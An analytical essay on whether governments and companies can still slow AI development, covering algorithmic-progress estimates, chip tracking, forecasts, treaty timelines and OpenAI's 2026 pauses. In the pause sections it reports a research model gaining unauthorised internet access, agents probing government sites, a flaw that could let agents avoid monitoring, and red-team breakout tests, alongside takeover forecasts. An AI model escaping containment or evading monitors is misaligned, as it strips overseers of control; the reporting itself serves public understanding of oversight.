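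A commenter objected that inefficient models such as Grok 3 had inflated the result, because almost any later model that matched them would look like a breakthrough. Scher removed Grok 3 and another suspect model, and the average fell from about 60 to 44, but the median stayed at 16. The commenter conceded that 3 was too low for this kind of progress and predicted a roughly thirteenfold fall over the next year. Scher also thought that quite likely, so they disagreed much less about the future than the headline suggests.

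Part of the difference is that researchers use one name for two quantities. *Catch-up* progress is how quickly followers can match what a leader has done with less compute, while *frontier* progress is how much leaders gain from better methods. Followers have an advantage because they can train a small model on a larger one's output, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute.

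Catch-up progress matters more for small unmonitored clusters, so the higher estimates are more relevant for now. During a halt, though, there would be no new, stronger models to distill from. People could still learn to reproduce today's best models with little compute, but going beyond them would probably be slower than recent catch-up progress suggests.

The data are also poor. AI companies often keep their training compute secret, and developers can tune models to do well on popular tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) directly estimated how much models improved at a fixed amount of compute, with results ranging from 0.1 to 1.6 units of capability a year. Three well-known estimates of g are all between about 3 and 4, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes, but one of them is only a guess by the head of Anthropic.

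A more basic problem is that g may depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Much of what looks like steady invention may therefore come from using a few inventions at increasing scale, and progress for small models has been far slower than people assumed.

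This result may support a plan that leaves only small clusters unmonitored, but the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in about a minute. Extrapolating the results to 10^23 FLOP gives a g of about 2.2, lower than the other estimates, though this excludes gains from later stages of training. The study is a reason to take low values of g seriously, but it doesn't show that a cluster of 16 H100s is too small to benefit.

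Ho reviewed all this in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026. His best guess was a g of 10, with an 80% chance that it was between 2 and 50, and he warned that his answer might change from day to day. If g is in that range, a thousandfold gap would close in 1.8 to 10 years. A government that wanted to be fairly safe would have to plan on having about two years, though it might well have ten.

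### What had changed by December 2026

Governments could still find most AI chips because, Barnett writes, relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power, and the supply chain remains narrow. But the danger depends on the number of untracked chips, not their share of the total, and production is growing very fast. Broadcom's shipments of the AI chips it makes with Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. If governments lost track of one in a thousand of those, the missing chips could together reach the draft's 10^24 limit in six days.

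Some chips are also going to China, where an American-led coalition would find them harder to track. Barnett cites reports that US prosecutors charged a technology company's co-founder in March 2026 with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, and that in May the US government cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese firms. Legal sales at least leave records, and under the plan China would be a founding member of the coalition, so the plan would fail to cover these chips only if China stayed out or hid them.

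The lag between open-weight and closed models shows how long governments might have between the first dangerous model and the first dangerous model that anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

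Other measures give longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. For hacking and cyberdefence, the UK AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* supports the upper end of that range. *How far behind are open models* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot train their models to pass.

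The lag has no clear downward trend. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when Meta published it in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. But the open models that reach the frontier's earlier level after a few months are now more capable, and they cannot be recalled once published. All these figures count only closed models that the public can use, so the lag behind the companies' internal models is probably longer. Open developers might also refuse to publish a dangerous model, or governments might forbid it, though Mozilla notes that the US government debated a ban this summer and decided against it.

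The automation of AI research has probably moved furthest. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 2% of their working days in spring 2025 and about 8% a year later. Writing code is only part of research, and these figures cover one project at one company, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's automation of model development is further evidence of the trend.

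If AI systems could do the research themselves, limits that rely on interviewing a few thousand human experts would achieve much less, and g might rise sharply. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* warns that AI could then become extremely powerful without more hardware, and that safeguards could quickly become insufficient. But according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, researchers have historically needed large amounts of compute to develop and confirm the biggest advances. If that remains true, monitoring large clusters would slow automated researchers as well as human ones.

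Automation also raises the possibility that one of the almost irreversible events has already happened. Barnett's definition includes any model that could "substantially" help to build a catastrophically dangerous one, but he doesn't say how much help is substantial. He writes as though no existing model qualifies. Someone who sets a low threshold could say that the frontier models of late 2026 qualify, and that the easier version of the plan is already out of date.

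### Whether governments would get a warning

Barnett concludes that there are "no reliable indicators before a point of no return". Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and before a model is trained, nobody knows what it will be able to do. He therefore wants governments to act early instead of waiting for evidence that may come too late.

Governments can measure where chips go, how quickly the cost of copying old models falls, how far open models lag and how much research AI does. But they don't know what value of each measure would mean that AI development could no longer be restrained. Scher and colleagues write that steady progress, with the compute needed falling threefold a year, would give plenty of notice, whereas a sudden invention might give very little. The transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at that rate.

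If the point of no return cannot be recognized in advance, nobody can be sure that it is still ahead. Barnett believes that governments still have an opportunity to restrain AI development, but he relies on the same kind of evidence that he considers too weak to show when that opportunity ends.

The lack of a signal also doesn't establish how early to act, since the same reasoning would have applied in 2015, when there was little to monitor. The case for acting now has to depend on the downsides of each action, and most of Barnett's recommendations have small ones. He recommends that governments find out where AI chips are, keep chip-making equipment from spreading, fund research on monitoring, make AI companies report capabilities and incidents, and exchange information with rival powers. His argument is convincing for measures like these, many of which would be useful even if no government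 ever halted AI development. For example, a country that knows where its chips are can also enforce its export controls.

It does much less to justify an immediate halt, which Barnett says he is not recommending. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo useful AI, end America's technological lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. A government that adopted it ten years too soon would face these drawbacks for ten extra years. They answer that waiting could force governments to control how people use AI as well as how companies train it. That is a good reason to prefer early action if a dangerous model is close, but not if it is decades away.

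### Who would hold the power

A regime that can stop AI development could also abuse that ability. The draft's governing council would at first consist of only the United States and China, each with a veto. Their governments would monitor researchers, decide which ideas scientists may publish and control access to the most valuable computers in the world. Even Barnett's milder proposals would concentrate some power. He suggests selling fewer chips to small buyers, who would rent computing power remotely instead. This would make universities and small companies more dependent on a few giant providers.

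Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because between one and ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. This is hard to reconcile with their main argument that developers are not on track to align a superintelligence. If that argument is right, the people who build it won't control it. The reply is more persuasive to readers who doubt the main argument, but those readers have less reason to want a halt. Scher and colleagues also suggest safeguards such as narrow legal powers and openness about how governments use them. These would help, but they would be hard to enforce on a two-member council with no higher authority.

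### Whether compute limits would work

Governments want to limit what models can do, and compute is only a substitute for that. Scher and colleagues would prefer to restrict capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict them before training. A compute threshold can therefore be too high to stop a dangerous model or so low that it bans harmless ones. Ho also observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is a problem for a rule that assumes capabilities rise with compute.

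A threshold that stops working after three years may still be worth having, because it would give researchers three more years to work on alignment. Governments could also still take harsher measures. Under the draft, they would switch off any chips whose use they could not verify, with inspectors present to confirm it. Scher and colleagues think that if governments dismantled both the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Restraint may therefore still be possible after the point of no return for Barnett's plan, but it would be far more expensive and so less likely.

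Another reason for caution is that the plan, the grades and the highest estimate of g all come from the same small team at MIRI. Scher and colleagues call preventing superintelligence until the dangers are under control "the only acceptable solution", and people who want a halt soon have a motive to find that the opportunity is closing. Readers can use Epoch AI's estimate of g instead, and a value of 10 still halves the time that the older figure of 3 would allow. The grades rest on Barnett's judgement, so it would help if people who oppose a halt graded the same fifteen pathways. They would probably agree that nobody can recall published weights, but would be more likely to dispute whether anyone will soon train a model whose weights governments would need to recall.

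## Comparing the time prevention takes with the time left

A measure against a danger helps only if it starts working before the danger arrives, so its *lead time*, the time from decision to effect, must be shorter than the time left. Nobody knows either figure for AI, so people can only estimate the probability that a measure will work in time.

Suppose that in December 2026 someone thinks a danger has a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 and 75% by the end of 2030. By that estimate, a measure started that month has a 60% chance of being ready before the danger arrives if it takes one year, 40% if it takes two years and 25% if it takes four.

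These percentages make slow measures look better than they are, because they include futures in which the danger never arrives. If the danger has a 10% chance of never arriving, it arrives in 90 futures out of 100. In 15 of those 90 it arrives after 2030, so a four-year measure would be ready in time in only 17% of the futures in which it is needed.

| Lead time | Chance the danger has not arrived yet | Chance of being in time if the danger does come |
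|---|---|---|
| One year | 60% | 56% |
| Two years | 40% | 33% |
| Four years | 25% | 17% |

A slow measure can still be the better one if it removes more of the risk. Say a one-year measure removes 30% of the risk when it is in time, and a treaty removes 80% but takes four years. Their preventable shares are 17% (0.56 × 30%) and 13% (0.17 × 80%), so the weaker measure wins narrowly. If governments could finish the treaty in two years, its share would be 27% and it would win easily. (This assumes that the danger is equally severe whenever it comes.)

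Uncertainty about the lead time also changes the result. Suppose a law has a 50% chance of taking one year, a 25% chance of taking two and a 25% chance of taking four. The average is two years, but the chance of the law taking effect before the danger arrives is 46%, because the possibility of finishing early raises the chance more than the possibility of finishing late lowers it. Using only the average would give 40%, which is slightly too pessimistic. The calculation also assumes that the law's timing and the danger's timing are unrelated, which is doubtful, since a frightening incident might make governments work faster.

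Slowing AI development increases the time left. If companies delayed the danger by a year, a two-year measure would have the same 60% chance that a one-year measure has now. Waiting a year to start a one-year measure cuts its chance from 60% to 40%.

### How much time forecasters think is left

The 40% in the example is invented, but it lies within the 35–65% range that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give this range as the chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every task will arrive before 2028. All the forecasters also now think a *superhuman AI researcher* will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down a lot. This milestone is reached once an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than keep the best ones in the world and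 give up AI.

Kokotajlo, who had expected the first milestone soonest, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The main reason for the change was a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 (roughly 2 to the power of 0.8). Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

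They then tried several ways of projecting when the superhuman researcher would arrive.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgement about what to research | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how many research tasks Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
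| Run their full model, keeping only the cases that fit METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The close agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the five pieces of evidence are not independent. Most of them depend on METR's report or on what people inside AI companies say about their own work, which Lifland and colleagues admit may be too optimistic. METR's estimate is also imprecise. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and the same conversion then gives a speed-up from AI of between 1.2 and 2.4. A speed-up of 1.2 would give much less reason to revise anything.

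The group has also revised its forecasts often. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported barely any change in their forecasts and somewhat more confidence in them. If one report can shift a forecast so far in three months, the forecast might shift again in either direction. But the METR report is evidence on the most important question here, whether AI is already speeding up AI research, and most slower forecasts came out before it.

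In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He is cautious mainly because the measurements are noisy, and when progress is accelerating, a small error in the estimated rate of acceleration moves the predicted date a long way. He also thinks some people are overreacting to news they should have expected, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own pace for months. He notes that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, is more alarmed than the others and thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months.

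*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review from early 2026 by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, reports much slower estimates. Prediction markets, and models based on trends in computing power and investment, put human-level AI in the 2030s. The latest large survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. The same researchers gave 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines. Rewording a question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years, so 2047 is only a rough estimate. The survey also dates from 2023, and its median was 13 years earlier than the previous year's.

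Definitions do not explain all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They disagree about whether current methods can produce powerful AI, how fast each gain leads to the next, and how quickly the world adopts the results. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at only about 6%, but that was before METR's report.

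These dates are forecasts of when AI will reach certain capabilities, not of when a catastrophe will happen. A superhuman AI researcher might build something uncontrollable within months, or a company might keep the researcher confined for years. Mowshowitz thinks it possible but unlikely that humanity will pass a full point of no return in 2027, although he gives the superhuman researcher nearly even odds for that year. Treating a capability forecast as the time left therefore assumes that the danger begins as soon as the capability exists. That assumption is sensible for measures that have to be in place beforehand, such as limits on training, but too strict for measures that could still work afterwards.

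### How long laws and treaties have taken

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Most of the high-risk rules have been postponed to December 2027, six years and seven months after the proposal. They will apply to public bodies' older systems more than nine years after the proposal.

The part of the Act that matters most for frontier models took less time. The Commission's proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers were 19 months into the process when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They then added such rules, which began to apply in August 2025, two years and eight months after ChatGPT's release. A legislature with a suitable bill already in progress can evidently respond to a new danger much sooner than one starting from nothing.

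The Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the usual example of a treaty that worked. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in June 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could damage the layer. Governments signed the protocol 13 years later, in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. At first it only required countries to halve their CFC consumption by the late 1990s. Later amendments required a complete phase-out.

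For most of the 13 years before the Montreal Protocol, governments had not decided to limit CFCs internationally, so the period mostly measures how long it took to persuade them rather than how long a treaty takes. The United States acted early, banning most CFC spray cans in 1978. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985, and governments signed the protocol 28 months later, after only about nine months of formal negotiation on it. People who cite the protocol to show that treaties can be quick leave out the decade of research and diplomacy that prepared it.

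The ozone treaty is somewhat reassuring about Irving's worry that governments will wait for experts to agree, because they signed it before scientists had settled what was causing the hole. The comparison is less encouraging in other respects. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, but nobody has a substitute to offer a company that wants to build superintelligence. The ozone layer can also recover, and scientists expect the Antarctic hole to close around 2066, so a late treaty could still do a great deal of good.

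Voluntary commitments are much faster. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

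| Measure | Counted from | Until | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, auditors hired | Signing | December 2026 (due) | Three months |
| Montreal Protocol, signing | Report of the ozone hole | September 1987 | Two years and four months |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Release of ChatGPT | August 2025 | Two years and eight months |
| EU AI Act, first bans | Proposal | February 2025 | Three years and nine months |
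| EU AI Act, most high-risk rules | Proposal | December 2027 (due) | Six years and seven months |
| Montreal Protocol, signing | First warning | September 1987 | Thirteen years |

Companies are due to have auditors in three months, but any safety benefit would come later. The auditors are due a month before the standards they will presumably check companies against, and a first audit could easily take until the summer. The accord is quick partly because its requirements are light. None of these deadlines requires a company to train fewer or smaller models, and because the accord is voluntary, the government has little power over a company that breaks it.

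If the AI Futures Project is right, even a law made as quickly as the EU's fastest response would probably not be in place before AI outperforms top experts. If Patel is right, a government that started now would have a fair chance of finishing such a law in time, but not one that took as long as the high-risk rules. Under the forecasts for the 2030s, governments would have time for nearly everything in the table except a second thirteen-year campaign. Which forecast is right therefore matters a great deal for treaties and ordinary laws, but very little for measures that take a few months.

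### What happened when OpenAI paused

Stopping a training run takes days. OpenAI did it twice in 2026, which is the best available evidence on whether an AI company can slow down.

The first pause followed the Hugging Face attack in July. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its unreleased model Astra. The company's own safety rules require it to slow development at that level. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* confirmed a wider slowdown and gave the attack and the Astra results as the two reasons.

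OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026), the largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks, while researchers did smaller runs to test the safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. Many experiments in which Astra could run code or use the internet also remained suspended. Mia Glaese, a safety lead at OpenAI, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (2026).

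OpenAI also introduced a monitoring system that is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour. If staff can't dismiss the alert as a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they have to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the models it monitors, which is roughly what the company will pay for one safeguard without being forced to.

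OpenAI's two-week pause in training frontier models didn't delay its next model for long. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that Altman still expected to launch a new model soon and thought the pause would affect later ones. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, when Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for the model had left the company so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

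The second pause came within weeks. On 20 September, a research model gained internet access that it was not supposed to have (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had paused training of its latest models. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again in future (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). Training resumed on 1 October, so the pause lasted at most 11 days, or six if it began with the announcement.

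Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its security and barred the models from the internet during the pause. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found before restarting. Around the time OpenAI disclosed this in late October, METR and Redwood Research published a pilot review from earlier in the year that had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents avoid monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

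OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. By a count from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Google DeepMind released four in the seven weeks up to 18 November, so the first came out at about the time OpenAI restarted. Meta introduced its Muse Wonder models on 12 October, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. These releases show that none of these companies held back finished products to wait for OpenAI, but they don't prove that none slowed their training, because some of the models had probably been trained before September.

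### What the pauses show about a longer slowdown

The pauses show that an AI company can stop even if its competitors don't. OpenAI stopped its most advanced training twice without an agreement or a law, and it didn't fall behind. In mid-November, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2 for the best score on Epoch's capabilities index.

But the two pauses together lasted at most 25 days. The best score on Epoch's index had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a pause that short would lose only about one point of progress. A six-month pause would lose about seven, more than the five points by which Fable 5.2 beat the previous record. Nothing OpenAI did in 2026 shows that it would accept a loss that large.

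The pauses also gained very little time for other measures. In the example at the start of the section, the chance that the danger has arrived grows by 20 percentage points during 2028. If every company had stopped for 25 days and this had delayed the danger by 25 days, a measure that takes two years would have had a 41.4% chance of being ready in time, instead of 40%. Since only one company stopped, the real gain was presumably smaller. OpenAI still benefited from the time, which it used to repair its own defences.

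OpenAI also stopped because something had already gone wrong, and restarted once it had made another escape less likely. A slowdown meant to prevent extinction would have to begin before the serious failure, and would probably have to meet a harder condition before ending, such as good evidence that a model's aims are safe, for which there is no accepted test yet. OpenAI's decision to hold back the largest run, partly to collect evidence of alignment, came closer to this kind of slowdown than either of the short pauses.

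Outsiders can't easily tell why a company pauses. Some of the Chinese readers whom 刘 cites suspected that the pause was marketing, or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened action in the Senate about a week before the August announcement. A company short of computing power might also lose less than usual by stopping training. OpenAI's stated reasons may still be true, but a rival company deciding whether to stop as well would want more evidence than a blog post, and a rival government would want even more.

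### The heads of the companies call for a slowdown

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown. He argued that work on preventing the risks needed time to catch up with the models' growing abilities, and that progress would still seem fast even with a slowdown, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). He also asked for independent auditors and international rules. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

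In another Axios article, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, Berkowitz (2026) reported Amodei's warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, which would be March 2027. If he is right, only measures that companies take themselves or that governments have already started could be in time. The auditors and standards of the White House accord would barely qualify.

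The agreement was weaker than it appeared. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was not among the leaders Isaac named. In August, during OpenAI's first slowdown, he had argued that the real danger was the concentration of AI in a few companies, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026). By 16 September, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported disagreement over a coordinated slowdown. Two months later, Lifland and colleagues were still calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which suggests the September promises had not produced a pause.

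Supporters of a joint slowdown can fairly reply that 12 weeks is not long for rivals to work out who would slow down, by how much and who would check. Just before Amodei's essay, Altman told his staff that he was considering a joint voluntary pause. In August he promised to "act unilaterally in the meantime", and in September he did. But there is still no sign that two companies have stopped together.

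### Washington and Beijing

American companies could slow down together for only a limited time before Chinese companies caught up. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading Chinese company is about six months behind, so the United States would still be ahead after a pause of two or three months, but probably not after two years unless China paused too. Chinese developers might also slow down if they had no new American models to learn from.

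Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in the week of OpenAI's second pause. They agreed to share information about the dangers of AI and to coordinate efforts to keep it safe. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there. A channel for sharing warnings can help in an emergency, and the draft international agreement would need something like it. But sharing information doesn't require either country to slow down, and American policy at the moment is to go as fast as possible. Trump signed the accord four days after OpenAI announced its pause, so he evidently accepts some safety measures as long as they don't limit the pace of development.

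Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the November elections and take over in January 2027, but the president who signs laws stays the same. The newsletter Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely and that campaign groups in favour of AI safety did well, though it doubted that AI had decided many races. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas, which take little time to arrange and don't need the president's signature.

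A law that limits the pace of AI development needs the president's signature, unless two-thirds of both houses override a veto. Trump's term ends in January 2029. Waiting for his successor would mean Congress could not begin for just over two years, and in the example there is about a 60% chance that the danger would have arrived by then. A serious incident or a change in public pressure might persuade Trump sooner. He called AI fears overblown in September, but he has already signed one agreement that he might not have signed in the spring.

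## Testing the judgement against past cases and later evidence

Nobody can yet check whether governments or companies will slow AI development in time. But people have warned for decades that it was, or soon would be, too late to deal with other dangers, and some of those warnings are old enough to compare with what happened. People can also decide now which events in the next few years would count against their view, and then see whether those events occur.

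### Three old warnings and one late rescue

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy told reporters he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were about seven in 1975, and there are nine today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

Kennedy's forecast was conditional, though people sometimes cite it as a failed prophecy. It included the words "unless we are successful", and he was estimating the risk if governments carried on as they were, to argue for a ban on nuclear tests. Governments signed a partial ban that August and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Historians disagree about how much the treaties achieved, since American promises to defend allies and the difficulty of building a bomb also held countries back. The low count shows that a weapon many governments wanted can spread far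 more slowly than a well-informed president feared, but it doesn't prove that Kennedy exaggerated, because people did much of what he urged.

In January 1999, Scott McNealy, the chief executive of the computer company Sun Microsystems, claimed that it was too late to protect privacy. "You have zero privacy anyway," he told reporters. "Get over it." But Americans still had a great deal of privacy to lose, and they later lost much of it. Facebook didn't exist until 2004, the iPhone until 2007, or the facial recognition company Clearview until about 2017. McNealy was launching a technology for connecting household devices, so he had a motive to tell customers not to worry. Hours before he spoke, Intel had given in to protests by privacy campaigners and agreed to switch off, by default, a serial number in its new chip that could have identified people's computers online.

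The climate claim was more respectable. Scientists and journalists used to say that about another half a degree Celsius of warming was "in the pipeline" whatever people did about emissions. The figure came from models that held the amount of carbon dioxide in the air constant. But if people stopped emitting carbon dioxide, the amount in the air would fall, because oceans and plants would go on absorbing it. This fall would roughly offset the further warming expected as the oceans slowly heated up. In 2020, Andrew MacDougall and colleagues compared 18 models. Fifty years after carbon dioxide emissions stopped, the temperature in the models was between 0.36°C lower and 0.29°C higher than when they stopped, with an average of 0.07°C lower.

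So most of the warming that had seemed unavoidable would come from future emissions. McNealy made a similar mistake when he treated data that companies had yet to collect as if they already had it. However, the climate result covers only carbon dioxide, and nobody can stop emissions overnight. Sea level would also keep rising for centuries even if emissions stopped, so some harm from climate change can no longer be avoided.

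Tasmania's government acted too late to save the thylacine, a striped marsupial predator the size of a large dog. It paid hunters more than 2,000 bounties between 1888 and 1909. In 1928 its advisers proposed a reserve for any that remained. It gave the species legal protection in July 1936, and the last known thylacine died in Hobart's zoo 59 days later. A few may have survived in the bush for years, so a huge rescue effort might conceivably have worked. But it must have become too late for a hunting ban alone to save the species well before 1936, while thylacines were still alive and a ban would have been easy to pass.

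These cases do not show that people are usually wrong when they say it is too late. People remember a failed prophecy because it failed, but when a warning comes true, they tend to remember the disaster rather than the warning.

### Which past cases to compare AI with

A fairer test is to collect past cases without knowing how they ended. A *reference class* is a set of past cases similar enough to a new one to be used for a starting estimate. Choosing a reference class is difficult because any new case belongs to many classes, which can give very different estimates.

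The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rough rule that can be applied to events that have never happened. If something has happened in none of n past cases, the rule puts its chance in the next case at 1/(n + 2). Someone could apply it to the question of whether superintelligence will kill everyone:

| Reference class | Past cases (rough guesses) | Chance for the next case |
|---|---|---|
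| Major inventions | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Technologies that could kill millions of people | 10 | 8% |
| Technologies that outperform people at nearly everything | 0 | 50% |

The 50% in the last row isn't evidence of danger, because the rule gives 50% for anything with no past cases at all.

Disagreements about AI often start with this choice. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which sceptics and worried experts tried to understand each other. The sceptics tended to start from the view that the world usually changes slowly, so sudden extinction is unlikely. The worried experts started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

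Both starting points are reasonable, but each leaves out something important. The slowly changing world contains almost no cases of a technology that could make its own plans, while mammoths did not build humans, test them for years or keep a way to switch them off. Which omission matters more depends on whether people will still be able to test and switch off AI much more capable than they are. That is the original dispute, so the reference class can't settle it.

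A good class of past cases is much easier to find for the claim about social damage. The cases should share whatever decides the outcome, even if they look different. Whether people can recover from a privacy loss depends largely on who holds the data and whether a regulator can reach them, so the dumping of waste by foreign companies may be a better comparison than the invention of the camera. It also helps to write down the rule for including cases before looking up how they ended, and to search for unremarkable ones, such as a faulty system that officials quietly switched off. If two or three sensible classes then give similar estimates, the result deserves some trust, but a range from 0.1% to 50% would mean that past cases can't provide a usable estimate.

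### Why survivors cannot count their own extinctions

We can't estimate the risk of human extinction by counting past human extinctions, because anyone alive to count them would find none, whether the risk had been high or low. If 1,000 civilisations each faced a 10% risk of extinction per century, about 349 would remain after ten centuries. If the risk were 0.1% per century, about 990 would remain. In both cases, historians in every surviving civilisation would find that their own kind had never died out.

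Philosophers disagree about whether people can learn anything about a danger from having survived it. Some think they can't, because survivors could not have observed any other outcome. Others compare survivors to a man who survives a firing squad. He could not have observed his own death, but he has good reason to suspect that the soldiers meant to miss. The comparison is hard to dismiss, but it matters little for AI. Humanity's long survival came before anyone could build superintelligence, so it can at most reassure people about older dangers.

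Survivors can count the extinctions of other species and the disasters that killed many people but not everyone. They can also count near misses, such as false alarms that could have started a nuclear war. But the record of near misses may look too reassuring, because the most dangerous incidents are the most likely to leave nobody alive to count them.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "Lucretius problem" for the broader mistake of inferring future risks only from past experience. It sorts possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies on history considers only the first group. For frontier models, that group is nearly empty, and the analyst may mistake the scarcity of past catastrophes for evidence of safety.

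### Why nobody can score an extinction forecast

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the *Brier score*. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always forecasts 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 20%, and another puts it at 0.1%. If humanity survives, their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.000001, so the second forecaster scores far better. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Whenever the forecasts can be scored, the lower one therefore scores better, and a forecast of zero scores best, even if the real risk was 20%.

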